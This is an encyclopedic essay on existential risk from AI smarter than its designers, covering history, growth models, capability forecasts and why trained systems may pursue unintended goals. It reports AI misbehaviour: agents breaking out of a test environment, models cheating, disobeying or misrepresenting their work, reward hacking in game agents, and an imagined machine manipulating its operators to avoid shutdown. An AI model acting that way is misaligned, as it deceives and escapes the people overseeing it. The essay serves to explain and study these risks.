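# Existential risk from AI smarter than its designers, and the case for taking it seriously now

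## The claim, its terms and its history

Existential risk from artificial intelligence is the possibility that AI systems more capable than their builders will escape human control and cause human extinction, or some other catastrophe from which humanity cannot recover. The idea is older than the electronic computer, but for most of its history it was discussed mainly by novelists and a few mathematicians. It reached company boardrooms, governments and the news only in the last dozen years. Some people who take the risk seriously expect that building such a system would lead to catastrophe, while others think catastrophe is improbable but still worth acting to prevent. Some critics reject the reasoning, and others think focusing on it distracts from the damage that AI already does.

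Those who warn that AI smarter than its designers is dangerous usually also argue that people would have to take precautions before it exists, because they could lose control of it for good.

### Terms

Superintelligence means an AI system that far exceeds the best humans in nearly all cognitive work. The philosopher Nick Bostrom popularised a similar definition, and counted scientific creativity, strategic planning and social skill as cognitive work. A stricter definition appears in *The Problem* (2024), a position paper from the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), a nonprofit that expects superintelligence to be lethal. The paper requires an AI to surpass humans substantially in all capacities, including economic and military ones. Artificial general intelligence (AGI) is a weaker notion, meaning a system at least as good as humans at most or all intellectual tasks. A system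 could become dangerous before it met any of these definitions, if it were far better than any person at breaking into computers and at persuasion but mediocre at much else.

An existential risk is a risk of human extinction or of another permanent loss of humanity's future prospects. A worldwide dictatorship that used AI surveillance and indoctrination to make its own overthrow impossible would be an existential catastrophe, even if everyone under it lived to old age. A war that killed a billion people but left the survivors able to rebuild would not count as one.

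Loss of control is a state in which people can no longer correct, restrain or shut down an AI system that acts against their wishes. The term excludes a badly behaved system that people can still switch off, because they can fix it. It also excludes a system that nobody can switch off but that does what people want, although that arrangement is precarious. Alignment means making an AI system's goals and behaviour match what its designers or users intend, and a system that fails this is misaligned. An aligned system can still do great harm if its user intends harm, but that is misuse, a different problem from the one discussed here.

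### How developers make present models

Developers produce the behaviour of a present-day AI model by training it, rather than by writing a set of rules. A large language model, the kind of system behind chatbots, is a neural network, a long chain of arithmetic whose output depends on billions of adjustable numbers called parameters. These start at random values. Developers run an enormous body of text through the network, which predicts each next word (strictly, each next fragment of a word) from the words before it. After every batch of predictions, a training program calculates which small change to each parameter would have made the correct words more probable, and makes those changes. Over trillions of predictions, the network comes to encode grammar, facts and patterns of reasoning, because these help with prediction. A later stage adjusts the same parameters by reward. People or other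 models rate sample answers, or developers set tasks with a checkable result, such as code that must pass a test, and the training program strengthens whatever in the network led to high scores. This kind of training helps a model work as an agent, a system that carries out multi-step tasks by using tools and acting on other systems.

The developers choose the data, the design of the network and the way of scoring it, but not what the network learns in order to score well, which they understand only in part. The philosopher Müller wrote in *Ethics of Artificial Intelligence* (2020) that a machine-learning system extracts patterns from data, and that the programmer does not really know which patterns it has used. He had in mind systems that refuse a credit card or deny bail, and he wrote before chatbots came into general use. Researchers have since learned to interpret fragments of large networks,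 but they cannot yet read a model's goals, if it has any, the way a programmer reads source code. A wrong result in conventional software usually traces back to a line that somebody wrote, whereas in a trained model it results from a huge number of small adjustments, and the usual remedy is more training, followed by more tests of how the model behaves.

### The argument in five premises

The case for taking the risk seriously now comes down to five premises:

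1. People will build AI systems that surpass their designers.
2. Such systems may have goals that nobody intended.
3. People may be unable to correct them.
4. The result could be permanent.
5. The chance of this is large enough, and the remedies slow enough, to warrant action now.

Premises 1 to 4 concern the danger. Premise 5 concerns what to do about it.

Because the argument is worded with "may" and "could", a reader who grants everything it says about the danger has accepted only that a disaster is possible, not that it is likely. Premise 5 therefore depends on a judgement about likelihood, as well as one about how long the remedies take. A reader can accept premises 1 to 4 and reject premise 5 on the ground that the chance is tiny, or that nobody can design useful safeguards for a machine that does not exist. Someone who doubts each step can still accept premise 5, because even a small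 chance of a permanent disaster may justify a good deal of effort.

Critics who dispute the danger itself need to refute only one premise. Yann LeCun, a computer scientist and one of the best-known sceptics, disputes premise 2, arguing that a machine will have no drive to preserve itself unless somebody builds one in. A critic who thinks people will always be able to correct their machines denies premise 3. If that is right, unintended goals are an ordinary engineering defect, which developers find and repair.

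MIRI states a much stronger version: there is no ceiling on AI at the human level, a superintelligence is "very likely" to be goal-oriented and "very likely" to pursue the wrong goals, and building one with the wrong goals would be lethally dangerous. MIRI also holds that a sufficiently aggressive policy response can avert the catastrophe. On this view, human extinction is the expected outcome of building superintelligence with anything like the field's current understanding and methods. The forecast does not rule out a safe machine built with much better knowledge. Evidence strong enough to support "may" can be far too weak to support "very likely", and many disputes on the subject arise because people defend one version against objections to the other.

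### From Butler to Good

The novelist Samuel Butler described this fear in 1863 in an essay called *Darwin among the Machines*. He predicted that people would find themselves "the inferior race" and proposed destroying every machine at once, as quoted in *AI Risk & Opportunity* (Muehlhauser, 2012), a timeline of early ideas on the subject. Butler reasoned by analogy with evolution. He could not say how machines would come to rule, because those of his day supplied power and did nothing like thinking.

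Alan Turing, the mathematician whose work underlies the modern computer, gave two BBC talks on the subject in or about 1951, each making a different point. One, on 15 May 1951, was part of a series in which five British pioneers described their machines. *Five 1951 BBC Broadcasts on Automatic Calculating Machines* (Jones, 2004) reconstructs the series from transcripts. An earlier speaker, Douglas Hartree, had assured listeners that a computer carries out its instructions "literally and blindly", and had cited Ada Lovelace's dictum that a machine can do only what we know how to order it to do. Turing accepted that a machine can do only what we order, but argued that we need not know the consequences of our orders when we give them. This is an early form of premise 2, and it doesn't require the machine to disobey.

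Turing (1951) raised the prospect of machines in charge in *Intelligent Machinery, A Heretical Theory*, a talk he gave on a radio discussion programme called The '51 Society. He said that once machine thinking had started, it would probably not take long "to outstrip our feeble powers" (quoted in Muehlhauser). The machines would not die, and they could sharpen their wits by conversing with one another, so we should expect them at some stage "to take control". Turing cited Butler's novel *Erewhon* for the idea and added a way it could happen, through machines that learn. He did not explain why the machines' aims should conflict with ours.

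Norbert Wiener, the founder of cybernetics (the study of control and communication in animals and machines), concluded in *Some Moral and Technical Consequences of Automation* (1960) that machines that learn were no longer completely under their makers' control, and that their designers lost the understanding of how they reached their conclusions. His example was a checkers program developed at IBM. Programs of this type gave numerical weights to factors such as the value of the pieces and their mobility, and between games they revised the weights to fit the record of wins and losses. After 10 to 20 hours of this, the checkers program could beat the person who had programmed it. Wiener's observation is more apt now, because programmers then picked the factors by hand, while a modern neural network learns the factors in training too.

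Wiener then imagined a learning machine in charge of nuclear weapons. Nobody could train it on real wars, so its programmers would have to use war games. If the rules for winning the game did not match what the country wanted, the machine might well find a policy that won on points at the cost of national survival. Researchers now call this kind of failure reward hacking, which means scoring well on the measure used in training or testing without doing what the measure was meant to capture. In Wiener's milder example, a bottle factory is programmed for maximum productivity, and its owner goes bankrupt with a huge stock of unsaleable bottles before he learns that he should have stopped six months earlier. Wiener wrote that anyone who uses a machine too fast to interrupt had better be sure that "the purpose put into the machine is the purpose which we really desire".

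Wiener's account of lost control, which bears on premise 3, is less familiar and does not involve a machine that fights back. He compared the operator to a patient with locomotor ataxia, whose muscles are sound but who falls over because no signals tell him where his limbs are. Similarly, an operator may have a working off switch but not know that it is time to use it. The machine only has to be faster than its operator, not more intelligent. Wiener did not think machines were about to overtake people in general, and he expected the brain to stay ahead at some level of reasoning for a long time. But he saw a lasting conflict in wanting a servant who is both clever and obedient, and wrote that complete subservience and complete intelligence "do not go together".

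I. J. Good, a British statistician who had worked with Turing on wartime codebreaking, gave the idea its most quoted form in a paper that bibliographies date to 1965 or 1966. Good (1966) defined an "ultraintelligent machine" as one that far surpasses any person at every intellectual activity. Since designing machines is one of those activities, such a machine could design better ones, and the first would be "the last invention that man need ever make". People often omit his condition that the machine be "docile enough to tell us how to keep it under control".

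Good was in favour of building such a machine. The organism.earth page *All quotes from Irving John Good* includes his statement that human survival depends on building one early, and his forecast that one would more likely than not exist by the end of the twentieth century. The forecast was wrong, which is a reason to be wary of predicted dates in this field, but that doesn't affect his reasoning about what would follow if somebody built the machine.

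By 1970 Good had grown more worried about control. In a passage that Muehlhauser reproduces, he answered the suggestion that people could cut the power. He wrote that the machine could recommend its own operators, advise paying them well, and favour older men with little fear of losing their jobs. Later it could replace them with robots and have its opponents ridiculed and, if necessary, imprisoned. He concluded that people should watch the machine's "motivation", as they do with politicians. He also proposed an association to study the matter, because the repercussions would be enormous even if the chance of an early arrival was small. This reasoning is premise 5 in outline. He hoped that people would have thoroughly discussed the safeguards by 1980.

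### From Bostrom to the bookshops

Little organised work followed for three decades. Bostrom's *Superintelligence* (2014) collected the scattered arguments into a single case and filled its largest gap by explaining why a machine's aims would conflict with ours. He argued that high intelligence is compatible with almost any final goal, and that systems with very different final goals would have similar reasons to stay in operation and gain resources. He added that a misaligned system might behave well until people could no longer stop it, so good behaviour in tests would be a poor guide to its later behaviour. Like Good, he also saw a benefit, since a superintelligence might protect humanity from other dangerous technologies.

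In *Human Compatible* (2019), Stuart Russell, co-author of the standard university textbook on AI, used Wiener's problem to criticise his own field. AI researchers had assumed that people give a machine a fixed objective, which it then pursues as well as it can. Russell argued that this design becomes more dangerous as machines improve, because people cannot state their objectives completely. He proposed a research programme to build machines that remain uncertain about what people want and learn it from human behaviour. Such a machine would have a reason to let people switch it off, since their wish to do so is evidence that it has got something wrong.

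The Statement on AI Risk, released on 30 May 2023 by the Center for AI Safety, an American nonprofit, was a single sentence of 22 words. It called for "mitigating the risk of extinction from AI" to be a global priority, alongside pandemics and nuclear war, but gave no argument. David Krueger, then at the University of Cambridge, had suggested the single sentence because more people could agree on it than on a long letter. Over a hundred professors of AI signed it, including Geoffrey Hinton and Yoshua Bengio, who had shared the Turing Award for their work on neural networks. The heads of OpenAI, Google DeepMind and Anthropic, three of the companies building the most capable models, also signed.

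The signatures showed that concern about extinction was no longer a fringe position among experts, but not that the concern was correct. The sentence they signed gave no mechanism, probability or remedy. Critics such as the computer scientist Timnit Gebru objected that some of the people warning of the danger had invested billions in AI companies. Commercial motives are a reason to discount the executives' signatures, but a weaker reason to discount the professors'.

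In contrast to the brief consensus statement, *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*, a book by Eliezer Yudkowsky and Nate Soares of MIRI published in September 2025, argued the strong version of the case for general readers and called for an international halt to the work. A month later, hundreds of public figures, including Nobel laureates and former national security officials, signed an open letter calling for a prohibition on developing superintelligence until there was broad scientific consensus that it could be done safely and strong public support for doing it.

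### Autumn 2026

Existential risk from AI became mainstream news in autumn 2026 through events that reporters could cover without resolving the philosophical arguments. In July, OpenAI had disclosed that its agents had broken into the AI company Hugging Face while being tested in a supposedly isolated environment. In September, Jacob Coxon, a researcher who had worked at OpenAI and then at Anthropic, resigned and publicly criticised how both companies develop AI. Evan Hubinger, a leading safety researcher at Anthropic, called the risk from existing models low, but put the chance that AI kills everyone within ten years above one in ten. He also said that Anthropic had not solved the alignment of superintelligent systems and was not close to doing so.

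The same month, Anthropic acknowledged in the prospectus for its planned public share sale that AI could pose "catastrophic or existential risks to humanity". Companies list remote dangers in prospectuses partly to protect themselves from lawsuits, so the sentence is poor evidence of how likely the catastrophe is. But Anthropic made the claim to investors, in a document that lawyers check line by line.

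## Whether AI will surpass its designers, and how quickly

Premise 1 is that people will build AI systems that surpass their designers. Some systems, such as IBM's checkers program, did so long ago at single tasks. The dispute is over whether a system will do so at nearly all cognitive work, and how quickly. If AI overtakes people gradually, people will have decades to study systems slightly more capable than themselves and learn how to correct them. If it happens within months, they may have only one generation of such systems to practise on, or none.

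The classic reason to expect AI to improve quickly is I. J. Good's argument that a machine better than people at designing machines would build a better one, which would build a better one again. Toby Ord, in *The Dynamics of Intelligence Explosions* (2026), quotes Good's conclusion that there would "unquestionably" be an "intelligence explosion".

Good's argument does not fully support that conclusion. A better designer can build a better machine, but Good did not show how much better it would be or how long the work would take. Suppose the first machine builds one that is 10% more capable, which builds one 5% more capable than itself, then 2.5%, with the gain halving each time. The improvements never stop, yet no machine is more than about 21% more capable than the first. Whether progress accelerates or levels off depends on the size and speed of each improvement, which Good did not know.

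Premise 1 can also be true without an intelligence explosion. If human researchers keep improving AI at the current rate, and nothing stops progress at the human level, AI will surpass them.

### A simple growth model

Suppose that AI does all the research on AI, and let A stand for its capability. A simple model of the feedback is

dA/dt = cA^p

The left side is the speed of progress, the constant c sets the overall pace, and p is how strongly the speed depends on AI's current capability, A. To double, A must grow by an amount equal to itself, at a speed proportional to A^p. The time for a doubling is therefore proportional to A^(1−p), and each doubling takes 2^(1−p) times as long as the last.

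If p is 1, every doubling takes the same time, which is ordinary exponential growth. If p is 1.2, each doubling takes about 87% as long as the one before. With a first doubling of 12 months, the second takes about 10.4 months and the third about 9.1, and infinitely many doublings would take about 93 months in total. If p is 0.8, each doubling takes about 15% longer than the one before. Starting from the same 12 months, ten doublings, a roughly thousandfold gain, take just under six years if p is 1.2, ten years if p is 1, and about twenty years if p is 0.8. The 12 months is an arbitrary starting value, and a first doubling of six months would halve all these times.

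The exponent p combines two opposing effects, which Ord sets out using a standard model from the economics of growth. More researchers make faster progress, but doubling their number less than doubles their output, because they duplicate each other's work and are hard to coordinate. Economists represent this with an exponent λ, which is at most 1. Ideas also get harder to find as researchers use up the easy ones, and the exponent β represents this effect. If A measures how efficiently AI runs, so that doubling A lets the same chips run twice as many AI researchers, then p = 1 + λ − β. With λ at 0.6, raising β from 0.4 to 0.8 lowers p from 1.2 to 0.8, so a moderate difference in how quickly ideas get harder to find separates an explosion from a slowdown.

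Nobody has measured these exponents well. Researchers usually estimate their ratio, λ/β, instead. Progress accelerates if the ratio is above 1 and slows if it is below 1. *The software intelligence explosion debate needs experiments* (Ho and Whitfill, 2025) estimates the ratio from the history of AI research. Its central estimates for three subfields lie between 1.2 and 1.9, but the range of uncertainty extends below 1. For language models, one measure of research effort was the number of published papers on language processing, which leaves out ideas from other parts of AI. Researchers, chips and money also all grew together over the period, so it is unclear how much each contributed to progress. The ratio alone also does not determine p. A ratio of 1.5 gives a p of 1.2 if λ is 0.6, but 1.1 if λ is 0.3.

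In *What if automating AI R&D triggers an intelligence explosion?*, Chan, Winter and colleagues (2026) calculate that AI progress would become ten times faster within about a year and a half if the ratios were in the range of the central estimates, AI R&D were fully automated and there were no other bottleneck. A year of progress at today's pace would then take about five weeks.

No real process reaches infinity after 93 months, and Ord is not sure that anyone in the field thinks one would. He also shows that the equation makes infinity too easy to reach, because it treats improvement as continuous. In practice, somebody has to design, train and test each new system before it can contribute. Ord calls the time this takes the generation time. He proves that capability can grow without limit before a fixed date only if generation times shrink towards zero, fast enough that their sum is finite.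 His example comes from Ray Solomonoff, an early AI theorist, who imagined AI taking over the work of doubling the speed of computers. If the first doubling takes two years, the second takes one, because the AI researchers now run twice as fast. The third takes six months, and continuing the pattern fits infinitely many doublings into four years.

Generation times almost certainly have a floor, since training and testing take time, but progress could still be very fast. If generations in Solomonoff's loop stopped getting shorter at one month, computers would still become about four thousand times faster every year. Ord concludes that such loops, if they take off at all, will by default grow faster than exponentially but never reach infinity.

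Ord also points out that when A measures efficiency, the equation describes a growing number of AI researchers who are no cleverer than before, which makes the model a weaker guide to superintelligence. He treats this as a lower bound, because AI could also research ways to make itself more intelligent, but nobody has a good equation for that.

### Diminishing returns and bottlenecks

The philosopher David Thorstad argues in *Against the Singularity Hypothesis* (2024) that people who predict an intelligence explosion assume very fast growth over a long period with too little evidence. One of his reasons is that ideas get harder to find. The economist Nicholas Bloom and colleagues found that keeping the number of transistors on a chip doubling on schedule takes about 18 times as many researchers as it did in the early 1970s. Thorstad also points out that exponential growth in computing power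 has often produced only linear gains in what programs achieve, such as in chess ratings.

In the chip example, the number of researchers rose 18-fold while chip density rose more than a millionfold. If the research workforce had grown in step with density, as Good's loop assumes for AI, it would have grown much faster than the difficulty of the research. Diminishing returns are real, but they prevent an intelligence explosion only if they are steep enough. Estimates for AI research are too rough to settle this. Their range of uncertainty includes both outcomes, so they don't support Good's claim that an explosion would "unquestionably" happen. Thorstad's complaint about the evidence has held up better than any prediction that growth must slow down.

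Compute (chips and the power to run them) may limit AI progress more than ideas do. Chan and colleagues estimate that once AI reaches expert level in AI research at running costs like today's, one frontier developer's existing chips could run the equivalent of at least millions of top human researchers. But these AI researchers would also need chips for their experiments, and if the experiments are large, most of the researchers would be waiting for chips.

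How large the experiments must be is an open question. According to Chan and colleagues, the limited data suggest that better software alone cannot produce an explosion if experiments have to grow in proportion to the largest training runs. They would have to if tricks that work on small models often fail on big ones. But developers already predict some properties of large models from very small ones, and better researchers might improve those predictions. A machine-generated summary of Ho and Whitfill's post on the Effective Altruism Forum says that if compute accounts for about two thirds of what produces progress, the returns to adding researchers fall by a factor of about three, which puts them below 1.

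Training a frontier model can take three months or more, which limits how quickly one generation can follow another, although developers can also improve an existing model repeatedly without starting again. Data are another constraint. Chan and colleagues expect the supply of internet text to grow too slowly to sustain even the present rate of progress after 2028. In mathematics and programming, models can instead learn from their own attempts, because a computer can check the answers. This is partly true of AI research too, where an AI agent can change a training program, run it and see whether the result improved.

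Experiments in the physical world are slower. Luuk (2026), in *AI Governance Should Prioritize Control and Knowledge Boundaries Over Limiting Intelligence*, models research as picking hypotheses and testing them. Intelligence helps a researcher pick better hypotheses but does not make the tests faster. Suppose one hypothesis in ten is good. A researcher who spots a good one nine times in ten, and guesses otherwise, then makes progress about 4.8 times as fast as one who spots it one time in ten. However rare good hypotheses are, the advantage never exceeds ninefold, the ratio of the two researchers' abilities to spot them. In Luuk's simulations, even a researcher who always made the best choice needed 902 units of time when tests were slow and 9.4 when they were a hundred times faster.

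The cap follows from the assumptions, but a cleverer researcher might design one test that settles ten questions, or find the answer in existing data, and many AI researchers could run tests in parallel. The result is better evidence about new drugs or materials than about software, and Luuk accepts that purely digital fields are the exception. Since AI research is largely digital, AI could become superhuman at designing AI while progress in biology or manufacturing stayed much slower. For the economy as a whole, Arvind Narayanan, a co-author of *AI as Normal Technology*, told Persuasion that bottlenecks will spread AI's effects over decades.

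### Whether intelligence is one thing

The psychologist Steven Pinker objects to the idea that intelligence is a single quantity that can keep rising. In an open letter in autumn 2026, he argued that accounts of AI doom treat intelligence as a kind of power and extrapolate it from animals to dull humans, clever humans and finally an all-knowing machine. He sees any intelligent system as a mechanism that solves some problems well and others badly, and that is limited by its knowledge of the world, which it can get only by observation and experiment.

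The blogger Scott Alexander replied in October 2026 that the argument for superintelligence needs no theory of intelligence. He argues that GPT-6 is more intelligent than GPT-3 in the ordinary sense, that a later model will be more intelligent than GPT-6, and that at some point the series will surpass humans. He accepts that progress will eventually level off, but sees no compelling argument that it will do so just below the human level. He adds that Pinker had expressed similar doubts since 2019, and had doubted that models would overcome particular failures that later models overcame.

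Alexander also cites Ruan, Maddison and Hashimoto, who found that a single factor accounts for about 80% of the variation in AI models' scores on a given benchmark, from grammar to software engineering, so models that are better at one thing tend to be better at the rest. He compares Pinker's argument to a joke paper by Ben Garfinkel and others on the impossibility of machines larger than people. Size has several dimensions, so it can be unclear whether a tall thin man is bigger than a short fat one, but a cruise ship is bigger than both.

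Alexander has the stronger argument here. A system can be good at some problems and bad at others and still outdo every human at nearly all of them, including those where it is relatively weak. AI's uneven abilities make it hard to say when it overtakes people, but they don't prevent it from doing so. The correlation between scores is weaker support than it seems, because it shows that models improve across the board as they get bigger and better trained, but only on the kinds of task that people have turned into benchmarks.

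Pinker's other point, about knowledge, is harder to dismiss, because correlations between test scores don't bear on it. Like Luuk's similar point, it is strongest against stories in which a machine deduces a new weapon in an afternoon. It is much weaker against the claim that AI will outdo its designers at designing AI, because most of the experiments in that field run on computers.

LeCun argues that language models, which are trained mainly to predict text, lack a proper model of the physical world and cannot plan well in it, so human-level AI will need a different design. He does expect machines to surpass people eventually, so he disputes how and when this will happen rather than premise 1. A difficulty for his view is that language models might help find the new design, since they already read papers, write code and run experiments, which make up a good deal of AI research.

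### What the capability measurements show

METR, an American nonprofit that tests AI models, measures a model's time horizon, which is how long a skilled person takes to do tasks that the model completes half the time. METR's *Time Horizon 1.1* (January 2026) gives 3.5 minutes for GPT-4, released in March 2023, and 214 minutes for GPT-5, released in August 2025, so the horizon doubled about six times in 29 months. A one-day horizon doesn't mean that a model can replace an employee for a day, because most of the tasks are self-contained pieces of software work that a computer can score, and a model that fails half the time needs supervision.

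The measure also no longer works for the most capable models. In May 2026 METR estimated a time horizon of at least 16 hours for an early version of Anthropic's Claude Mythos Preview, and warned that estimates above 16 hours are unreliable with its current tasks. Too few of those tasks are that long. Once a model solves most of the longest ones, METR can't distinguish a horizon of 20 hours from one of 200. Since then the chart has been poor evidence for either acceleration or a slowdown.

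The Epoch Capabilities Index, from the research organisation Epoch AI, avoids this problem by combining scores from many benchmarks on one scale, so harder tests can replace those that models have mastered. On Epoch's figures, the best model's score rose by about 15 points a year after April 2024, almost twice as fast as before, and the rate stayed roughly steady up to GPT-6 Astra in September 2026. If a runaway feedback loop had already begun, the rate ought to have kept increasing. But equal steps on the index need not mean equal gains in what AI can do. The trend is also weak evidence about p, because human researchers were still doing much of the work and developers were rapidly adding chips.

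A more direct sign of AI passing its designers, at least in one field, came in November 2026. Levent Alpöge, a mathematician at Anthropic, released a proof of the Riemann hypothesis, an 1859 conjecture about the distribution of prime numbers, which he said he had found with Claude. The proof is 17 million lines of code for Lean, a program that checks every step of a mathematical argument. A day later, the communities that maintain Lean and its mathematical library, Mathlib, certified the proof. *Lean verification of the Riemann Hypothesis* (2026), their joint statement on the Lean community blog, reports that dozens of people compiled the code, two independent tools confirmed that the theorem proved is the Riemann hypothesis and not an easier statement, and several separately written checkers accepted the proof.

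The Clay Mathematics Institute, which offers a million dollars for a solution to the Riemann hypothesis, still listed the problem as unsolved on 22 November, according to unwire.hk's *黎曼猜想證明獲 Lean 社群正式認證 Claude 協助破解 167 年數學難題* (2026). The institute's rules require publication, a wait of at least two years and general acceptance by mathematicians.

Hindustan Times' *Anthropic mathematician claims he and Claude proved Riemann Hypothesis* describes how Alpöge and Claude divided the work, which matters more here than the prize. Alpöge started from a 1969 proof of a similar statement in a simpler branch of mathematics, but that proof depends on a calculus technique that does not work for whole numbers. He found a substitute, a chain of transformations, and Claude worked out how long the chain had to be. Alpöge credits Claude with the crucial steps and wrote that near the end it "far outpaced me".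 He admits he is not yet an expert in the parts Claude worked out, and a machine-written draft of the argument runs to more than 250,000 pages.

The result shows that language models can do more than recombine what mathematicians already know. But computers can check answers more reliably in mathematics than in any other field, and current training methods need reliable checking. A person also chose the problem and supplied a central idea. The result is therefore strong evidence that AI can surpass experts in work that a machine can check, but much weaker evidence that it can surpass them in management, diplomacy or laboratory science.

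### How much AI research AI already does

Good's loop depends most on AI's ability to do AI research. Anthropic's figures, reported by Chan and colleagues, show that AI wrote over 80% of the company's approved code in May 2026, up from low single digits in January 2025. They also show that the share of research and development that AI completed with only high-level human supervision rose from 1% in March 2026 to 26% in August. According to GovAI's *What If Automating AI R&D Triggers an Intelligence Explosion?*, OpenAI reported in September that its systems routinely complete research tasks that would take staff days.

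The companies reported these numbers about themselves, and Anthropic used its own models to rate who had led the work. Even if accurate, the numbers measure how much of the work AI does, not how fast the work goes. If AI did its 26% instantly and the other 74% took as long as before, the work as a whole would go only about 1.35 times as fast. To double the pace this way, AI would have to do half the work instantly. The numbers are therefore consistent with Anthropic having found no sustained doubling of its pace of progress. In practice, the gain could be smaller if people spend the saved time checking what AI produced, or larger if AI also helps with the tasks that people still lead.

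*The Economics of Recursive Self-Improvement* (July 2026), by the economist Tom Cunningham and colleagues, studies how large the productivity gains from AI must be to set off an explosion. Citing this work, Chan and colleagues write that the gains have not yet reached that threshold, but that gains from newer systems are probably approaching it. So AI is speeding up its own development to some extent, but the feedback is not yet strong enough to sustain itself without people.

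The paper by Chan and colleagues, published on 28 September 2026, has more than twenty authors, including Hinton, Bengio, Jakub Pachocki of OpenAI and Jack Clark of Anthropic. They call the evidence preliminary and sometimes mixed, and conclude only that there is a "coherent pathway" to an intelligence explosion driven by better software alone. Some of them work for companies that gain from a reputation for building powerful systems, but insiders are also the people who can see the data, and Chan and colleagues ask governments to make companies report more of it. The most important missing data is how companies divide their research spending between human researchers, AI researchers and chips for experiments. Economists could use it to estimate the returns to research much better than they can by counting papers.

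The same paper reports that AI systems sometimes disobey instructions, cheat on tasks or misrepresent their work, and that GPT-6 fails some of OpenAI's debugging tasks that experienced researchers can complete in hours or days. If tasks like these are few but essential, people will remain the bottleneck for longer than the 26% figure suggests. However, the paper also cites tentative extrapolations in which AI can carry out research projects lasting months by mid-2028.

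### Arrival dates

Forecasts of when AI will match or surpass people differ by more than twenty years, partly because the forecasters are predicting different events. *AI 2027*, a scenario published in April 2025 by the AI Futures Project, a small forecasting group, is at the early end. In it, AI takes over AI research during 2027 and becomes superintelligent around the end of that year. The scenario described what could plausibly happen, and some of its authors gave later dates as their own best guesses. In November 2026 Alexandr Wang, Meta's chief AI officer, wrote that "Superintelligence is arriving", as Common Dreams reported. He runs a laboratory set up to build it, so he has both inside knowledge and an incentive to make that claim.

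In July 2026, users of the forecasting site Metaculus expected "weakly general AI" in August 2028 and the first general AI system in October 2032. The second forecast uses a harder test, which includes assembling a model car. The Forecasting Research Institute, which runs a standing panel of experts, asked about a system better than 90% of the professionals in every occupation that is not mainly physical. In its June 2026 results, the median expert gave an 80% chance that most of the panel would agree before 2100 that such a system exists. Assuming it arrives by then, the experts' median date was 2050, and the median for a group of forecasters with strong track records was 2047. AI researchers also gave 2047 for human-level AI in the 2023 AI Impacts survey.

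Of these dates, only the one in *AI 2027* is for superintelligence in the sense used here. But a system that met the Institute's standard could already do AI research better than most researchers, so anyone who accepts 2050 for such a system and thinks p is above 1 should expect superintelligence soon afterwards. Someone who thinks p is below 1 can accept Metaculus's date of 2032 and still expect a long wait for superintelligence.

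The track record gives little reason to trust anyone's precise forecasts. Good's date was too early, but more recent forecasts have often been too late, and the Institute says that its median expert appears to be substantially underestimating progress. Until recently some forecasters expected the Riemann hypothesis to remain unproven until 2035, according to Hindustan Times' *The Most Famous Problem in Math Was Just Solved by AI*. In October 2026 Terence Tao, one of the world's leading mathematicians, suggested that people and AI together might prove it by 2050, and Alpöge posted the proof the following month.

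## Why a capable system might pursue goals nobody intended

Premise 2 is that AI systems that surpass their designers may have goals that nobody intended. Here, a system has a goal if it steers towards some outcome across a range of situations, regardless of how it works internally or whether it has wishes or feelings. A chess program has the goal of winning in this sense, because it picks moves that lead to a win and picks different ones when its opponent blocks the first plan.

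An unintended goal can come from how developers score a system or from what the system learns in order to score well. In reward hacking, the score itself is wrong or incomplete. In goal misgeneralisation, the score is right, but the system learns to pursue something else that coincided with a high score during training. Neither requires superintelligence, and researchers have produced both in simple video games. A separate argument, about instrumental goals, explains why such errors could become dangerous in a sufficiently capable system.

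### Reward hacking

In 2016 OpenAI trained a program to play CoastRunners, a boat-racing game. A person would try to finish ahead of the other boats, but OpenAI rewarded the program for the game's points, which come from hitting targets along the course. The program found a lagoon where three targets kept reappearing and drove in circles, hitting them repeatedly. Its boat caught fire, crashed into other boats and never finished the race, yet the program scored on average about 20% more than human players.

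The program did the task it was trained to do, and nothing in its training referred to winning the race. Likewise, the owner of Wiener's bottle factory asked for productivity when he wanted profit.

A more direct form of reward hacking is to tamper with the score. *AGI-08 Talk*, by the computer scientist Steve Omohundro (2009), describes an imagined chess robot with an internal counter of games won. If its goal is to make the counter as high as possible, it can increase the number without playing chess. Omohundro thought designers could avoid this by defining the goal as the outcome they want in the world. That is hard to do with present methods, because training can only reward what is measured.

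Most useful work also has no measure as reliable as a points total. If people rate a model's answers, training rewards a wrong answer that looks right to them as much as a correct one. Making the system more capable does not remove the problem, because it also becomes better at finding answers that fool the raters.

Developers regularly correct faulty scores once they notice them, and anybody watching the boat could see that something was wrong. The problem is harder when nobody can judge the work. Lean could check the Riemann proof, which was far too long for a human rater, but no similar tool can check a business strategy or an assessment of whether the next AI model is safe.

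### Goal misgeneralisation

In 2022 Lauro Langosco, David Krueger and colleagues trained an agent on CoinRun, a game in which a character runs and jumps past obstacles to reach a coin. They rewarded the agent only for getting the coin, which was exactly what they wanted it to do. During training, the coin was always at the right-hand end of the level. When the researchers put the coin somewhere else, the agent often ran past it to the end.

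The agent still dodged obstacles skilfully in the new levels, so its abilities had carried over, but the intended goal had not. Getting the coin and reaching the right-hand end had earned the same reward in every training level, so the reward did not favour either goal. A better reward function would not have helped, because the existing one was already correct. The remedy is to move the coin around during training, but somebody first has to notice that it is always at the right-hand end.

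That is easy with one coin in a cartoon landscape and much harder with a general-purpose assistant. "Do what people want" and "do what people will approve of" lead to different behaviour only when people can't tell whether they got what they wanted, and in those cases training gives the least information about which of the two a model has learned.

CoinRun shows only that goal misgeneralisation can happen. Chatbots follow instructions sensibly in many situations that were not in their training, so the intended behaviour often does carry over. This is a good reason to doubt MIRI's claim that a superintelligence is "very likely" to pursue the wrong goals. But in most of those situations people remain in charge, as they were in training. Developers cannot train a system on real examples of having more power than everyone else, so its behaviour in that position would have to carry over from quite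 different cases.

### Whether intelligence brings better goals

Greater intelligence would not by itself correct these failures. A clever enough boat-racing program would probably infer that its designers meant it to finish the race, but a system that pursues points would use that information only where it helped to get points.

Bostrom (2012) called the general form of this idea the orthogonality thesis in *The Superintelligent Will*. It holds that almost any level of intelligence could in principle go with almost any final goal, meaning a goal pursued for its own sake. He used "intelligence" to mean "skill at prediction, planning, and means-ends reasoning in general". The search for a good plan works much the same way whatever the plan is for, so a superintelligence could have counting the grains of sand on a beach or calculating the decimals of pi as its final goal. He allowed a few exceptions.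 A very simple system could not hold a complicated goal, and a mind with an urgent desire to be stupid might not stay intelligent for long.

The orthogonality thesis concerns logical possibility, as Bostrom wrote in a footnote. *A tale of 2.5 orthogonality theses*, a post on the Effective Altruism Forum, argues that people defend it as a claim about possibility but then use it as though it showed that hostile AI was likely. Bostrom also wrote that an AI that valued only the decimals of pi would probably be technically easier to build than one that valued human welfare. That is a separate claim and needs separate evidence. It is plausible if programmers write the goal by hand, since the pi goal is short and human welfare is hard to define. It is much less obvious for models trained on human writing, because they learn a great deal about what people value by learning to predict the text.

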